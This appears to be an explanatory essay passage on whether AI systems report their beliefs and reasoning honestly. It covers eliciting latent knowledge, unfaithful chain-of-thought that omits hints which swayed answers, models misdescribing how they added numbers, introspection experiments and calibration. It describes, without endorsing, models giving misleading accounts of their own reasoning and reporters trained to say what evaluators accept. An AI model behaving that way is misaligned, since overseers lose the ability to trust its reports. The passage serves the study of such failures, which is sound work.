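*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training systems to report their beliefs. In its example, a system reads the temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather report and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly, but the system may be able to infer it.

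An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information to work out the answer, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a good way to train for honesty.

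However, training can reward only the answers that an evaluator accepts. Suppose the evaluator assumes that warm, dry days are sunny, which is correct for every day in the training data. After training, a strong wind blows dust across the sky on some warm, dry days. The system infers from the wind speed that the sun is hidden, but the evaluator doesn't. An honest reporter would say that the sun is hidden, while a reporter that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept would say that the day is sunny.

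| Day | Honest answer | Answer the evaluator would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry (in training) | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cold and wet (in training) | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Warm, dry and dusty (after training) | Not sunny | Sunny |

Both reporters get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour either reporter may produce the dishonest one. The result is worse if the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training. If a tenth of the training days were dusty, for example, the evaluator would accept 90% of the honest reporter's answers and all of the dishonest reporter's, so any system that got the highest possible score would be dishonest.

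This is the problem of induction again, since a finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The problem arises for people too, since a pupil whose teacher is always right in class might learn the subject or just learn to say what the teacher thinks.

The proofs assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. Most importantly, they assume that the training method does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training. Real methods have inductive biases, which might favour either reporter, and the theorem does not give the probability of getting an honest one. So despite the paper's title, the theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It also covers only methods that rely on behaviour. A method that examined the system's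 internals might tell the two reporters apart, but Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Reasoning that omits the hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often improves the answer, and it looks like an explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that for the reasoning to be faithful, the prompt should influence the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt influences the answer by some other route, the reasoning may be a rationalisation.

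Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 openly available models acknowledge what influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. A language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases.

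| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and a model's size made little difference. The rate also depended on how Young counted, since a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%. So none of these figures measures how often models explain themselves truthfully in ordinary use, but they show that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

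Final answers leave out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 similar cases for words that referred to the hint. In 55.4% of them, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint about two thirds of the time. These figures may still overstate how often models disclose the hint's influence, because "the professor chose B, but let me check" mentions the hint without admitting that it had any influence.

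Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that reached answers through illogical steps without acknowledging them. To test whether the models could recognise these steps, the researchers showed them their own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 faulty solutions. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors, but Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so its flags are weak evidence of awareness.

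*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to find the answer. For example, a model that has to multiply two long numbers on the page probably relies on what it writes. But models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and the later text explains little. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) found that about 22% of 1,000 recent papers relied on chains of thought as explanations despite these problems.

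We could also compare the written reasoning with what happens inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal values into words at each step of its reasoning, then train a classifier on the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

### Learning to explain addition

A language model can give a false explanation of how it did a simple sum. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other determined that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

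The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. This is unsurprising, because training adjusted the model's weights until its sums were right, while its explanations came from texts in which people describe how they add. Ordinary training never involves checking whether the explanation matches the calculation.

Researchers have tried to close this gap by training models on facts about their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, began by looking for odd mistakes and editing the prompts to find their causes. For example, they gave Gemma-3-27B a short program that picks a random number from 2 to 11, and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they were not a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the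 model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused it.

They then trained two other models on thousands of questions about whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models got much better at answering these questions, even for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. So training on examples can make some of a system's reports about itself more accurate. But training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results, and some of the explanations misled capable readers with confident but wrong predictions.

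Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models had what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing about themselves that an outsider lacks. For example, you can usually tell that you are hungry without watching what you do, but other people have to infer it from your behaviour. The researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model had privileged access, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, but it did no better. The trained models seem to have learned about themselves much as an attentive observer would.

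*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), however, cites a study by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model trained on its outputs did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such privileged access as mixed.

Karvonen and colleagues also report a discouraging result for checking self-reports against a model's internal values. They gave another AI system three tools for reading these values, and none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Methods that change the internal values, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California, might do better, but this study did not allow them.

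### Can a model notice an injected thought?

Researchers can test introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether the model reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's internal values for text in capital letters and subtracted its values for ordinary text. Lindsey then "injected" the concept of capital letters into another conversation by adding the difference to the model's values. Lindsey told the model that a concept might be injected and asked whether it noticed anything.

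In one example, the model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about loudness, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at a suitable strength and location.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. This dependence must be internal, which excludes reports that a model bases on reading its own output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that fails this condition. The model seemed able to report its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, but its reports followed the style of the text it had written. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state it reports.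 An injection of "love" could make a model write "I am thinking about love" without the model representing that it is in that state. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the Claude models met this last condition.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may have detected only that something was unusual. They repeated the experiment with openly available models and added a condition in which they left the internal values alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two models that had detected injections fairly well often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

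Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their objection also applies better to detecting an injection than to naming the injected concept, since a general sense that something is odd would not lead a model to name shouting. But once the model noticed something odd, the injected concept might have directly influenced its choice of words. So the Claude models' reports sometimes depended on their internal states, but we can't yet say that the models observed those states.

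### Stated confidence

Training has a better chance of making a report true when someone can check it. This is the case when a model says how likely its answer is to be right. The model is well calibrated if

P(answer is correct | stated confidence is c) = c

for every level of confidence c. For example, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct.

We can directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose its answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time, and we penalise it by (c − o)², where c is its stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it always states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it always claims certainty, the average is 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when it states 70%.

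In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly. But some training can damage this ability. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before it was trained with human feedback, and matched it less closely afterwards.

A well-calibrated model has part of what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, because it can estimate how reliable its answers are. It can do this without knowing why it gave them, since it could have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The penalty also requires someone to know the correct answers, so it doesn't solve the weather reporter's problem with sunshine.

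Earlier language models had difficulty talking about knowledge and belief. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told 15 models that the user believed something, then asked whether the user believed it. When the belief was false, the models correctly answered yes only 54.4% of the time. They often seemed to judge whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it.

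### Facts a model never states

A model may also contain information that it fails to report when asked. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three openly available language models. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers, formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

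If a question has two correct answers and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A model that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them has a K of about 0.83.

They scored each answer externally, using the probabilities the model gave to its words, and internally, using a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's hidden states. On average, the internal score gave a K about 40% higher than the external one. In some cases, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

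Does the model know these answers? Kate, the nervous examinee, at least wrote the correct answer, "1603". A model that never produces the right answer is more like the tree whose rings show its age, unless it uses the information for something else. Gekhman and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean the ability to rank answers, a weaker requirement than most philosophers would accept.

Failing to report these facts also doesn't make the model dishonest, because nothing suggests it is withholding them. We can recover some of them by looking inside the model, but the classifier had to learn from answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. If we used it on questions that nobody can answer, we would again be relying on it to generalise correctly.

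### Stockings and photographs

People are not always good at reporting their reasons either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

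Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about a situation often suggested the same reasons as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour by using common-sense theories rather than by observing its causes. Claude's account of addition has a similar origin, and the comparison with outsiders resembles the test in which a second model learned to predict the first.

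In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

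Lindsey found something similar in Claude. When he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, Claude later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal values, Claude accepted the word as its own. It seemed to compare the word with what it had been about to say, which the people with the wrong photographs often failed to do.

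These experiments are consistent with people knowing some of their reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast can usually say so. The failure rates of people and models are also hard to compare, because Young's hints were written in the prompt, where a model could quote them, while the position of the stockings was much less obvious. Young also tried moving the hinted answer to first place in the list, which is closer to the stockings experiment, but this changed too few answers to include in the main comparison.

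In *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, Thomson, van Stein and colleagues ask what justifies demanding explanations from AI when human decisions are so opaque. They suggest that we may trust a doctor's diagnosis over a more accurate program's partly because the program is new. If so, we are holding AI to a stricter standard than we hold people to, and patients could die because a better program is kept out of use.

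But we have reasons to ask more of machines than of people. A bank may use one model for millions of applications, so a hidden fault will affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice. We also know from a lifetime's experience how people go wrong, and we can hold them responsible when they do. That experience may mislead us about a model, which can produce a human-sounding explanation of a process very different from human reasoning. It is also easier to ask more of a machine because we can run it again with one detail changed, while a judge can't decide the same case afresh.

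When much depends on a human decision, we often don't rely on the person's own account of it either. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send out matching CVs under different names and compare the replies. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test when they renamed a program's inputs. So we can demand better evidence than self-reports from both people and machines, even if it is much easier to get from machines.
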